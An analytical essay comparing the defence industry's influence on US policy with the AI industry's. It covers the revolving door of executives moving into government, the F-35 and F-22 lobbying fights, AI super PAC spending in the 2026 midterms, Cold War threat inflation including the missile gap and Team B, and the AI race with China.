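In June 2025 the Army set up Detachment 201, a reserve unit for technology executives, and commissioned four of them as lieutenant colonels. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief and then an adviser to the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The four were to advise the Army part-time while keeping their civilian work.

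The Army said that the executives serving as reservists would not work on projects involving their own companies, and the ban on decisions that affect one's own finances covers reservists on duty. These limits guard against a repeat of the Druyun case. They would not stop an executive from advising the Army to rely far more on commercial AI, which would help every company in the business. The executive might believe that advice, and it might be right.

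Others took civilian posts in 2025. Michael Kratsios, who became the president's chief science adviser, came from Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI models. Two others had been partners at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI and xAI: Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, and Scott Kupor, the personnel chief, who is now on the Super Intelligence Force. David Sacks advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency while remaining at his own investment firm. He sold some of his holdings, and the White House gave him written waivers that year for AI and for cryptocurrency. His conflict of interest is the plainest of the four, because his firm's investments could gain from policies he was helping to write. A former partner who has sold everything no longer has that financial interest, but may still share the firm's outlook.

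Advisory boards follow looser rules. The Defense Policy Board, for instance, consists of outsiders who advise the defence secretary on strategy. The official who appoints an adviser to such a board may waive a conflict created by the adviser's investments after deciding that the need for the adviser's services outweighs it.

The labs have hired from government too. General Paul Nakasone retired as head of the National Security Agency and Cyber Command in February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. Nothing public connects him with the small award that Cyber Command later made to OpenAI. Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, but this did not protect the company from Hegseth's label in 2026. Connections to one administration may be worth little under the next, particularly when the dispute is with the president.

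These moves show that there is a channel for influence between the labs and the government, but there is little evidence so far that it has affected decisions. The share-price test is hard to repeat because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no publicly traded shares when most of these people moved. No study has compared their decisions with those of officials who had no ties to the industry.

### Whether the expertise is worth it

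Defenders of the revolving door argue that government needs people who understand the industry. GAO accepts that both sides benefit, because contractors gain skills and the Pentagon finds the contractors easier to deal with. Hartung and Fisher reply that, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, more than 90% of the senior officials who join the arms industry become lobbyists. But only five of the 26 four-star officers in their own data joined lobbying firms, and most of the 1,718 people in GAO's data had managed programmes and contracts. Directors and advisers can use their connections without registering as lobbyists, but the claim that the industry hires almost nobody for their expertise is too strong.

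Studies of regulators are perhaps more relevant to AI than studies of weapons buying, but their findings conflict. Emery and Faccio review several. In some, financial companies took fewer risks after hiring a former regulator, and some strict regulators had better job prospects than lenient ones, presumably because strictness showed competence. In others, patent examiners were more generous to companies that later hired them, and state insurance commissioners were more lenient before they moved to the industry. Commissioners were stricter where the law restricted such moves. An official who tests AI models and hopes to work at a lab could have reason to be either strict or lenient.

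Removing everyone with industry experience would probably make the government's judgement of AI worse. Officials who could not assess a model themselves would depend more on the labs' own forecasts, and someone who has trained such models is better placed to notice when a company exaggerates its progress or hides a weakness. This supports hiring a former engineer who has sold all shares in the company. It is a much weaker reason to appoint an active executive or investor, who would still have the same technical knowledge after selling the investments. Selling would not remove a belief that the country must build as fast as possible, however, and officials who share that belief may not notice how much of their advice depends on it. The remedy is to include people from outside the industry who know the technology and think differently, such as academics and independent testers.

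## Votes in Congress: local contracts, lobbying and campaign money

Former officials can help a company inside the Pentagon, but Congress must also fund its weapons every year. The Armed Services committees of the House and Senate write a bill that authorises each purchase, and the defence subcommittees of the two Appropriations committees provide the funds. Contractors aim their lobbying and campaign donations mainly at members of these panels. The full House and Senate then vote, so it helps a contractor to have suppliers in as many states as possible.

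### The F-35 and its suppliers

The largest example of this is Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter. Lockheed Martin's *Economic Impact* claims that the programme supports more than 290,000 jobs in 49 states and Puerto Rico and brings $72 billion a year into the American economy. The company used to publish a clickable map of each state's share of the work, and *Your piece of the F-35 pie* (2011) found only four states marked as having none. Texas, California and Florida have the most F-35 jobs, but New Hampshire has the most per resident, at 319 for every 100,000, according to Axios' *These states have the most F-35 fighter jet jobs* (2025).

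These numbers come from people who want to sell the aircraft. The consultancy AeroDynamic Advisory's $72 billion combines an estimated $34 billion of direct activity with $38 billion from a multiplier, an assumption about how much further business each dollar creates. In 2014 Lockheed claimed 32,500 direct and 92,500 indirect jobs, almost three indirect jobs for every direct one. William Hartung, a longstanding critic of the Pentagon, said this ratio was far higher than other studies suggested (Los Angeles Times, *Lockheed exaggerates number of jobs on F-35 program, new report says*, 2014). He thought the total was probably about half what Lockheed claimed (National Taxpayers Union, *New Report Raises Doubts about F-35 Jobs Claims*). Lockheed stood by its method. Neither side's figure accounts for the jobs that the same money would create elsewhere, and a Brown University study found that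 domestic spending creates more jobs than military spending (Defense One, *A Study the Defense Industry Will Hate*, 2017).

A member of Congress may not care much about the national total, because the plant in the district exists whichever multiplier is used to calculate that total. Between April and June 2026, about fifteen governors of both parties wrote to members of Congress in support of the F-35. Governor Greg Abbott (2026) of Texas asked the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee and the House defence appropriations subcommittee to buy 85 of the aircraft in 2027, citing 49,000 jobs and 141 suppliers in his state. Mike DeWine of Ohio also asked for 85, citing 391 companies. Tina Kotek of Oregon, a Democrat, asked for at least 85 and cited 4,800 jobs.

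Abbott and DeWine made the request in identical sentences, including the number of aircraft delivered the year before, and the programme's website collects the letters. Somebody probably sent the governors a draft, which would make the campaign less spontaneous than fifteen separate letters suggest, although the governors had a real interest in signing.

Campaign money goes to the same people as the letters. Lockheed's political action committee, which collects donations from employees and passes them to candidates and other committees, gave about $1.2 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to NOTUS's *Defense Contractors Pump Big Money Into Congressional Campaign Accounts Amid Iran War* (2026). Mike Rogers of Alabama, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee and was one of the four people Abbott wrote to, received $68,000 through his campaign that quarter.

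Hartung (2014), in *Playing the Defense Jobs Card Isn't Working Anymore*, argued that the F-35 program supported too few jobs in too few important places for jobs to decide its funding. The history of the F-22, Lockheed's previous stealth fighter, gives his argument some support.

### Why the F-22 lost

The F-22 had suppliers in 44 states, according to PBS, and Lockheed said the aircraft supported 25,000 direct and 70,000 indirect jobs. Forty-four senators signed a letter in January 2009 asking President Obama to keep it in production (Common Cause's *War Supplemental*). Lockheed advertised it as a source of American jobs and spent almost $6.5 million on all its lobbying in the first three months of that year. In April, Defence Secretary Robert Gates announced that production would stop at 187 aircraft. The House Armed Services Committee then approved twelve more by 31 votes to 30, the Center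 for Public Integrity (2009) reported. The Senate's defence bill included $1.75 billion for seven more, yet on 21 July the Senate voted 58 to 40 to remove that money.

The military's leaders did not want more of the aircraft. In the Congressional Record (2009), Senator Carl Levin, who sponsored the amendment with John McCain, quoted a letter in which Gates and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that two presidents, two defence secretaries, three chairmen of the Joint Chiefs and the current heads of the Air Force had all judged the existing fleet sufficient. The general in charge of the Air Force's combat aircraft disagreed and warned of a high risk. But senators who wanted to save jobs could not claim that the Pentagon had asked for the plane. Levin recalled Eisenhower's warning that the complex would push for more than the country needed, and said that this time "the senior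 military leadership is not pushing for more."

Obama threatened the first veto of his presidency, and Gates, Vice President Biden and the White House chief of staff all lobbied senators. "I've never seen the White House lobby like they've lobbied on this issue," said Saxby Chambliss of Georgia, whose state stood to lose many jobs, according to WBUR's *Senate Sides With Obama, Removes F-22 Money* (2009).

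The source of the money also mattered. The Senate committee had taken $1.75 billion from other parts of the military budget to pay for seven F-22s, and Levin's amendment put it back, including $400 million for personnel and $350 million for Army operations. Senators therefore had to choose between the F-22 and accounts that military bases across the country depend on.

Finally, Lockheed seems to have stopped fighting for the F-22. The Lexington Institute's *Lockheed Lobbyists Bystanders in F-22 Vote* (2009) says that soon after Gates's announcement the company decided to support his priorities, because they included all 2,443 planned F-35s. Its lobbyists answered legislators' questions but otherwise stayed out of the debate. This think tank is the only source for the account, but it makes commercial sense, since Lockheed had far more to gain from 2,443 F-35s than from seven more F-22s.

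Forty senators still voted for the F-22, only four fewer than had signed the January letter. Both Georgia senators voted to keep it, the Los Angeles Times (2009) reported. Local jobs could hold together a large minority, but two of the three parts of the iron triangle of service, contractor and committee no longer supported the plane.

The vote is much weaker evidence against the claim that the complex raises total military spending, because the Senate only moved the money to other military purposes. The House Appropriations Committee soon approved almost $2 billion for other projects the administration wanted to cut, including presidential helicopters and a second engine for the F-35 (Common Cause's *Defense Industry Still Winning the War over Funding*).

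### Whether contributions change votes

McCain led the fight against the F-22, but he was also among the senators who received the most money from Lockheed and Boeing, the plane's main makers. Common Cause's *Boeing and Lockheed Fly High as Senate Considers More Fighter Jets* puts his total at $82,975, a little below the $86,800 received by Daniel Inouye, who chaired the Appropriations Committee. This is only one senator, and his presidential run the year before may have attracted donations. But his case shows that a list of contributions isn't enough to determine what the donors got in return.

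As with defence plants, it is hard to tell whether campaign money changes votes, because companies give to members who already agree with them. Suppose that 60 of 100 members always vote for weapons and 40 never do, and that a contractor gives money to 50 of the first group and 10 of the second. Of the 60 who received money, 50 (83%) vote for the weapon, compared with 10 (25%) of the 40 who didn't. The money seems to raise support by 58 percentage points, although it changed no votes.

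Researchers try to correct for this by comparing members of the same party with similar beliefs and districts. In 2003, the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed dozens of studies of congressional votes on many subjects besides defence. In about three-quarters of the cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or had the opposite effect to the one expected. This is good evidence that contributions do not routinely buy floor votes.

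Contributions may still have influence at earlier stages, by getting a lobbyist a meeting or persuading a chairman to put an aircraft into a bill that nobody later challenges. Committee votes can also be very close, and one member switching sides could have reversed the 31–30 vote on the F-22. Contractors spend much more on lobbying than on candidates, partly because the law limits contributions. In the first quarter of 2009 they spent $31 million on lobbying and $3.2 million on contributions, by Common Cause's count.

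### Lobbying by the AI companies

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also examined political spending by the nine AI companies whose Pentagon funding it had counted. Their lobbying on defence rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Donations from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who oversee the Pentagon rose by about 60% between 2022 and 2024. But the Bulletin describes the AI companies' political spending as millions of dollars, compared with hundreds of millions for the five largest contractors. The amount Lockheed spent on lobbying in a single quarter of 2009 was not far below the nine companies' latest combined total, although it covered more than defence.

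Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 3,570 federal lobbyists, 26% of the total, worked on AI in 2025, up from 1,269 in 2021. The count measures interest in AI more than the labs' power, because most of these lobbyists also worked on other issues and the count doesn't separate those who wanted stricter rules from those who wanted looser ones.

Established military contractors are also adding AI to their weapons and budget requests, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. This could win AI the support of legislators with arms plants in their districts, even if no frontier lab opens an office there. However, the contractors would control the relationship with those legislators.

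### Arms plants and data centres

Data centres are the frontier labs' closest equivalent to a fighter-jet factory, but so far they have generated little local support. An arms plant employs skilled workers for decades, as do its suppliers in other towns. A data centre needs many builders for a year or two but a fairly small permanent staff, and Asian factories make most of its expensive chips. The best local argument for a data centre is probably that it can pay the county a lot in property tax.

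Taxpayers all over the country pay for an F-35, while the jobs are concentrated around particular factories. With a data centre, by contrast, people all over the country can use the models trained there, while the noise and new power lines are local. Neighbours may also pay more for electricity, depending on whether local rules let the utility spread the cost of new power stations and lines over all its customers or make the data centre cover the cost of its own supply.

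In November 2026, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted to restrict them, and cites an NBC exit poll in which two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In another exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (Daily Caller News Foundation, *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*).

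South Carolina's Republican governor, Henry McMaster, wrote to Congress in May asking for more F-35s and citing 1,700 jobs in the state. Six months later, the Republican candidate for the Senate, Darline Graham, lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". The nickname may not have decided the race, but a candidate in the state would be unlikely to attack an opponent for supporting the F-35.

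Data centres also lack the yearly vote that ties a legislator to an arms plant. If Congress stops buying F-35s, the production line will eventually close, so members have to defend it in every budget. Most of the labs' computing is privately funded, so a member who wants to help a data centre can support its permits or power supply but has no annual appropriation to protect.

### The 2026 midterm elections

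AI money entered the 2026 elections mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with the candidates they support. The two main super PAC networks had opposing goals.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife | Anthropic's Dario Amodei, $1 million, and other advocates of AI safety |
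| Aim | Light federal regulation that overrides state laws | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on the condition that the money not go towards elections. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks the disclosure rules. The totals are uncertain. Stan cites a tracker that counted $79 million of AI spending across 68 seats, well below the two networks' combined figures, perhaps because Public First includes activities that the tracker leaves out.

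The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and sought the Democratic nomination for a seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He still lost in June, which NDTV Profit calls perhaps Leading the Future's highest-profile achievement. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated an opponent without gaining an ally.

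Leading the Future also lost some of its support because of the fight. After protests from OpenAI's staff, Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said he would not give again. Other OpenAI employees were backing a rival committee, Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation. It spent more than $1 million against Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican whom Leading the Future supported.

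Leading the Future's record of 41 wins out of 48 is weak evidence of its power, because it spent its roughly $10 million for the general election mostly in safe seats, where its candidates would almost certainly have won anyway. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, including Flint, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and Graham, on whom it spent more than $4 million. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes a strategy of backing likely winners to reward loyalty and improve a group's success rate. The cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake used the same strategy and won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White's *Election results* counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or only leaning towards one party. Public First's lower success rate may partly reflect harder races, but there is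 no comparable breakdown of its results.

The losses don't clearly show how voters reacted to AI money either, because the election went strongly to the Democrats (Yglesias 2026, *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*). Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, and some would have lost with no AI money on either side.

The result also can't measure the power of "the AI industry" as a whole, because the industry was divided. Public First, a network backed by a leading AI company, campaigns for tighter limits on what AI companies make, and the arms industry has no obvious counterpart to it. The labs and their investors spent millions of dollars on opposite sides of a Manhattan primary, so they are not forming a single coalition against restraint. Both networks are still enthusiastic about AI itself.

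The spending may still have influenced legislators in ways that election results don't show. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, thinks Leading the Future wanted to frighten legislators away from regulating AI at all. That could work even where its candidates lose, though the ballot measures and exit polls give legislators a reason to fear voters more. Candidates who benefit from the network's spending also don't always side with its donors. Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, benefited from more than $2 million of its advertising and then came out in favour of state AI rules that the donors oppose.

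Blocking a law in Congress is easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators, one more than the 40 who voted to keep the F-22, can stop a federal safety law. Leading the Future's allies in safe seats could help block such a law. But the group's main aim, a federal law that overrides state laws, would also need 60 votes.

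## Threat estimates and the campaign against détente

Legislators who defend a weapon usually point to an enemy as well as to jobs. Most of them can't check the enemy's strength themselves, so they rely on estimates from people with access to secret evidence, some of whom work for the armed service that wants the weapon.

Threat inflation means presenting a rival as more dangerous or further ahead than the available evidence supports. An estimate can prove much too high without being inflated, because analysts with poor evidence make honest errors, though over many estimates some of these should be too low. Planners may also prepare for the worst case on purpose. According to the historian Raymond Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, American analysts in the Cold War reasoned that underestimating the Soviet Union could bring defeat, while overestimating it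 would only lead to more defenses than the country needed. This is sensible as long as everybody knows that the estimate is a worst case, but presenting it as the likely case is threat inflation.

Combining worst-case assumptions can also exaggerate a threat. To judge whether Soviet missiles could destroy American missiles in their silos, an analyst needs figures for the Soviet missiles' accuracy, explosive power and reliability. If each independently has a one in ten chance of being as high as the most pessimistic figure, the chance that all three are that high is one in a thousand. An analyst who picks the worst figure each time seems careful at every step but describes something very unlikely. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, fear of a "window of vulnerability" for American silos depended on choices like these. By the early 1990s the Pentagon accepted that it had overestimated the danger.

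### The missile gap

A few weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, a panel of civilian experts gave Eisenhower a secret report. The panel was known as the Gaither committee, after its first chairman. Eisenhower had asked it to study fallout shelters, but it assessed the whole nuclear balance. It warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground, and it recommended tens of billions of dollars in extra spending. Paul Nitze, who had called for the large military increases of 1950, helped to write the report. Eisenhower rejected most of the advice, but alarming accounts of the report soon appeared in the newspapers.

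The official intelligence estimates became alarming at the same time. From 1954 to early 1957 analysts had expected the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After Sputnik they moved the date to 1958 or 1959, in what Garthoff calls a "somewhat panicked reaction". They had already made a similar mistake about bombers. His figures allow a comparison of forecasts with what the Soviet Union later built:

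| Forecast | Number forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, estimates of 1955–57 | 700–800 | About 150, plus 50 used as tankers |
| ICBMs by mid-1961, estimate of December 1957 | Up to 500 | 4 |
| ICBMs by mid-1964, Air Force view of December 1960 | Up to 950 | 209 |
| ICBMs by 1969, estimate of October 1963 | 400–700 | 858 |
| ICBMs by mid-1970, estimate of October 1964 | 400–700 | 1,371 |

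During the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy accused the Eisenhower administration of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in missiles. Eisenhower doubted it, partly because photographs from U-2 spy planes had found no large deployment, but the flights were secret and had covered only part of the country. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in a private briefing that he saw no gap. Satellite photographs settled the matter later that year by showing that the United States was ahead.

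The pattern of errors gives some support to the idea that interest shaped the estimates. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, consistently gave the highest numbers. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest and came closest to the truth. But the State Department's intelligence office went nearly as high as the Air Force, though it had no missiles to buy. The evidence was also ambiguous enough that an honest analyst could have read it either way. When Soviet missile tests stopped for a long period in 1958 and 1959, the Air Force concluded that the missile worked and deployment had begun, while the CIA, Army and Navy suspected technical problems. The politicians are easier to fault, because they turned "up to 500" into a certain Soviet lead.

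The last two rows of the table are also hard to explain by interest alone. From 1963 to 1968 the agencies repeatedly forecast too few Soviet ICBMs because they assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough to deter an attack. Even the Air Force's dissenting figure in 1964 was too low. If the agencies had simply served the people who wanted new weapons, they would not have underestimated the Soviet force for six years. These errors later gave critics of the CIA their best argument.

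### How the Team B exercise came about

By the mid-1970s the United States and the Soviet Union had signed arms control agreements, and opponents of détente thought the CIA was too relaxed about Soviet intentions. In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed the agencies' work for the White House, proposed that outsiders study the same secret data as the CIA and write a competing assessment. William Colby, who ran the CIA, resisted and offered an internal review of the agency's past estimates instead. The board's executive secretary later said the review was so damning that Colby's successor, George Bush, "had absolutely no option" but to accept the outsiders. Bush agreed in June 1976.

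The board's members were mostly business executives, former officials and retired officers. Its three-man committee on the estimates consisted of Robert Galvin of Motorola, the physicist Edward Teller, who had championed the hydrogen bomb, and John Foster of TRW, a company that worked on American missiles and satellites. TRW could expect to gain if the government saw the Soviet Union as a greater threat. No evidence shows that this influenced Foster, and the board had a legitimate reason for concern because the forecasts of the 1960s had been too low.

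The exercise involved three outside panels. Those on Soviet air defences and missile accuracy worked well with the government's analysts, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). The third panel, on Soviet objectives, became famous as "Team B". Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia and a critic of détente, chaired it. In *Team B* (1986), Pipes recalls that the CIA had first approached two other people. He chose two members from the agency's list and proposed nine more, and the agency approved seven of the nine. The members included Nitze, Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency, and the young arms control official Paul Wolfowitz.

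Pipes denied that the board had picked a team to reach a given conclusion, and said he had not met any of its members before he took the post. But the panel's own report, which the CIA declassified as *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), says that the organisers "deliberately selected" people known to take "a more somber view" than the intelligence agencies. The panel's mandate was to find out whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more threatening than the official estimates said, and nobody appointed a second panel to make the best case that they were less threatening.

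### What Team B argued

The panel mainly accused CIA analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. Most American strategists regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide and nuclear weapons as useful only for deterrence. The panel thought the analysts relied too much on "hard" data, such as satellite photographs, and neglected "soft" data, such as Soviet military writing, in which officers discussed how to fight and win a nuclear war. It also argued that the analysts missed the purpose of the whole build-up because they studied each weapon separately.

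The panel concluded from this that the Soviet Union wanted global hegemony, used détente to weaken the West, and sought "the maximum possible measure of strategic superiority". It thought Soviet leaders might believe that a war-winning capability was within their reach, and warned that the threat could peak between 1980 and 1983. The panel admitted that it had only twelve weeks and that its report contained no net assessment, a systematic comparison of the two sides' strengths. It could therefore describe what Soviet leaders might want without judging whether they had any chance of getting it.

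The two sides met on 5 November 1976. The CIA sent junior analysts to argue with generals, professors and former ambassadors, and by Pipes's account one analyst froze when a panel member questioned him. The final official estimate, in December, was more pessimistic than the first draft, and Pipes thought it agreed with his panel on every essential point. He probably overstated his success, since the CIA still disagreed with the armed services in the estimate itself. Garthoff found that the panel had little direct effect, and the intelligence officer who had run the estimates replied to Pipes that concern had been growing for years, mainly because the Soviet programmes continued. The Senate committee also rejected a press claim that the panel had reversed the estimate.

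### How the findings reached the press

The exercise was secret, but the *Boston Globe* published a short account of it on 20 October, before the panel had finished. On 26 December the *New York Times* ran a front-page story headlined "New CIA Estimate Finds Soviet Seeks Superiority in Arms". Pipes gave the reporter an interview, after a senior CIA official told him that Bush had already done so. The Senate committee could not establish who leaked the story first.

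Jimmy Carter, who was about to become president, had promised to pursue a new arms treaty and cut $5 billion from the defence budget. Henry Kissinger, the outgoing secretary of state, said the exercise was an attempt to sabotage the treaty. Pipes replied that the board had proposed it more than a year before anybody knew who would win the election. This is a good answer to the charge that the exercise was a plot against Carter, but it reveals little about why it was leaked.

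The Senate committee concluded that outside review was a good idea, but that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome of the panel on objectives. In separate views attached to the report, Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan answered that it was reasonable to choose people who disagreed with the earlier estimates, since the purpose was to find out why those estimates had been too low. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the procedure without asking whether the panel was right.

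The inquiry's finding that the panel's membership was one-sided doesn't depend on the retired CIA officer who wrote the inquiry's first draft, because the panel said the same in its report. Pipes thought the officer's role made the inquiry biased, and he may have been right. Moynihan's defence is stronger, because a lawyer's brief for one side can be useful to a judge who also hears the other. But newspaper readers were told that a CIA estimate had found a Soviet drive for superiority, and they could not tell that the organisers had chosen the authors for their known views.

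### Team B against the later evidence

Garthoff, writing after the Soviet collapse, judged that virtually all the panel's criticisms of the official estimate had proved wrong. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the real number was 235. It predicted a mobile defence against missiles that never appeared, and it overestimated the accuracy of the largest Soviet missiles. It also thought competition from the civilian economy was unlikely to restrain Soviet strategic forces in the foreseeable future, but Soviet leaders had just cut the growth of military spending and kept it low for nine years.

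The panel's treatment of anti-submarine warfare is the clearest case of threat inflation. American intelligence had found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, and the panel regarded this absence as ominous. An analyst who reasons this way will see a threat whether or not the system is found.

The most detailed critical history is Anne Cahn's *Killing Detente: The Right Attacks the CIA* (1998). Cahn and Garthoff broadly agree about the panel's errors, but both had a stake in the question. Cahn had worked at the government's arms control agency, and Garthoff had written estimates for the CIA and helped negotiate the first strategic arms agreement. Garthoff also accepts that there was room for debate about Soviet intentions in 1976. The case against the panel is strongest on weapons that people could later count, such as bombers and missiles.

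Team B was partly right about Soviet doctrine. History News Network describes a later study sponsored by Andrew Marshall, a Pentagon strategist who had briefed Team B. The study found that American officials had played down the chance that the Soviet Union would strike first in a crisis if it expected an attack. It also found that they had exaggerated how aggressive Soviet leaders were, because they failed to see how far the Soviet arms industry was driving the build-up. Team B had taken the large number of Soviet weapons as evidence of a plan for domination, but many were built because arms factories had the influence to keep producing them. Team B had accused the CIA of assuming that the Soviet Union worked like America, but the two countries may have been more alike in the influence of their arms industries than either side in the debate thought.

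The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints extracts from the report, argues that some of the flaws the report identified still affect American assessments of rivals. Mirror-imaging is a real error, and the panel's mistake about Backfire bombers doesn't make its warning useless. But the panel replaced one assumption about Soviet thinking with another that it tested no better.

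### The two Committees on the Present Danger

Nitze also helped found the second Committee on the Present Danger, which turned these arguments into a public campaign. In April 1950 he had been the main author of NSC 68, the secret policy paper that called for rearmament. The paper used an intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, but it ignored the CIA's judgement that even 200 bombs would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. The CIA dropped that judgement two months later under pressure from other agencies. In December 1950 James Conant, the president of Harvard, and other prominent citizens formed the first Committee on the Present Danger to win public support for rearmament and for sending troops to Europe. Congress largely approved both, and the committee dissolved within a few years.

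The second committee began in the summer of 1976, while Team B was at work, but its founders waited until after the election to announce it. Its leaders came from both parties and included Dean Rusk, a former secretary of state, Lane Kirkland, a trade union leader, and David Packard, a founder of Hewlett-Packard. Pipes joined its executive committee in early 1977 and wrote two of its main statements. The committee held press conferences, commissioned opinion polls and published figures on the military balance. It campaigned in particular against SALT II, the proposed successor to the strategic arms agreement of 1972. The treaty would have limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, falling later to 2,250. The committee argued that these limits would preserve a Soviet advantage in large missiles.

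By early 1978 supporters of the treaty were arguing from the committee's premise, and the two sides disagreed mainly about the remedy. Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman, warned that without a treaty the United States would enter a race in which it was "already behind". Moynihan, who quoted him, said that Team B's view had gone "from heresy to respectability" in about a year.

The committee said it refused money from people and firms that earned a substantial part of their income from defence work. It applied this rule itself, and Packard's company had military customers, but the rule is still evidence against the idea that contractors hired the committee. The members' careers also suggest that they believed what they said. Nitze had argued for a larger military for nearly thirty years, in and out of government, and later angered some fellow hawks by seeking a compromise with Soviet negotiators.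 Contractors gained from the campaign without having to finance it, which fits Eisenhower's phrase about influence "whether sought or unsought" better than the idea of arms makers as "merchants of death".

Pipes counted nearly thirty committee members among Ronald Reagan's early appointments to high posts, and Reagan was a member himself. Eugene Rostow became head of the arms control agency, Richard Allen became national security adviser, and Nitze became a chief negotiator. This resembles the revolving door, except that these people brought a shared view of the Soviet Union into government, and most of them did not come from companies that sold weapons.

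### Why détente ended

Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II in June 1979, but the Senate never voted on it. Its prospects were already doubtful that autumn, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December ended them. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone the debate. Both countries nevertheless said they would respect the treaty's limits, and Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, largely kept to them until 1986. The committee's members were more successful at preventing ratification than at removing the limits, even when they held office.

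Soviet conduct explains much of the change in American opinion. Moscow supported Cuban troops in Angola from 1975 and in Ethiopia from 1977, and it began to deploy a new medium-range missile, the SS-20, against Europe. Domestic politics had also turned against détente before the campaign started. President Ford stopped using the word "détente" in early 1976, months before Team B met, under pressure from Reagan, his rival for the Republican nomination. None of the committee's leaders were in charge when the Carter administration increased defence spending and adopted a strategy for fighting a long nuclear war.

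The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Team B* raises the question of whether the outside experts of the 1970s contributed to the military build-up of the 1980s. They probably did, but nobody can say how much. If the Soviet Union had not invaded Afghanistan, the committee might have helped to defeat the treaty in a close vote, which would have been good evidence of its power. But the invasion would have doomed the treaty even without the campaign. Pipes wrote that his panel mostly stated what many people already thought but had not dared to say. The most defensible conclusion is that the campaign gave alarmed voters and senators a ready explanation of Soviet conduct and supplied Reagan with officials who believed it. It also prepared opinion for later fights, including those over missile defence.

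### The race with China

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade if trends did not change. It recommended doubling federal spending on non-military AI research every year to reach $32 billion in 2026.

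Schmidt continued to invest in AI companies while he led the commission. Critics objected that he was advising the government to spend more in an industry in which he held a large stake, and that the public could not see his full financial disclosures. Companies represented on the commission also sold cloud services to the government. The conflict of interest is plainer than any known among the leaders of the 1976 committee, which at least had a rule about its funding. This is a reason to check the commission's claims, but it doesn't make them false. Schmidt has not always argued for going faster, either. He co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns against an American crash programme.

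Unlike Team B, the commission published its report, and its members signed it. Its warning was also conditional. Proponents of the missile gap claimed that the United States was about to fall behind, whereas American officials usually say that the country leads in AI and must stay ahead. Threat inflation would therefore mean exaggerating how fast the lead is shrinking or how much harm would follow from losing it.

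The size of the American lead over China in AI depends on the measure. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from about 9% in January 2024 to under 2% in February 2025 on a popular public ranking where users choose between two models' answers. In a database of AI supercomputers compiled by the research group Epoch AI at about the same time, the United States had roughly three-quarters of the computing power and China about 15%, though the database covers only a fraction of the world's machines. Both measures may be right, because a company with less computing power can learn from rivals' published work and train a model that answers ordinary questions well, yet struggle to run it for as many users or to train the next, larger one.

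These measurements predate the models and data centres of 2026, so they can't show how large the gap was by the end of that year. Rankings also cover only released models, and a company may keep its best one private.

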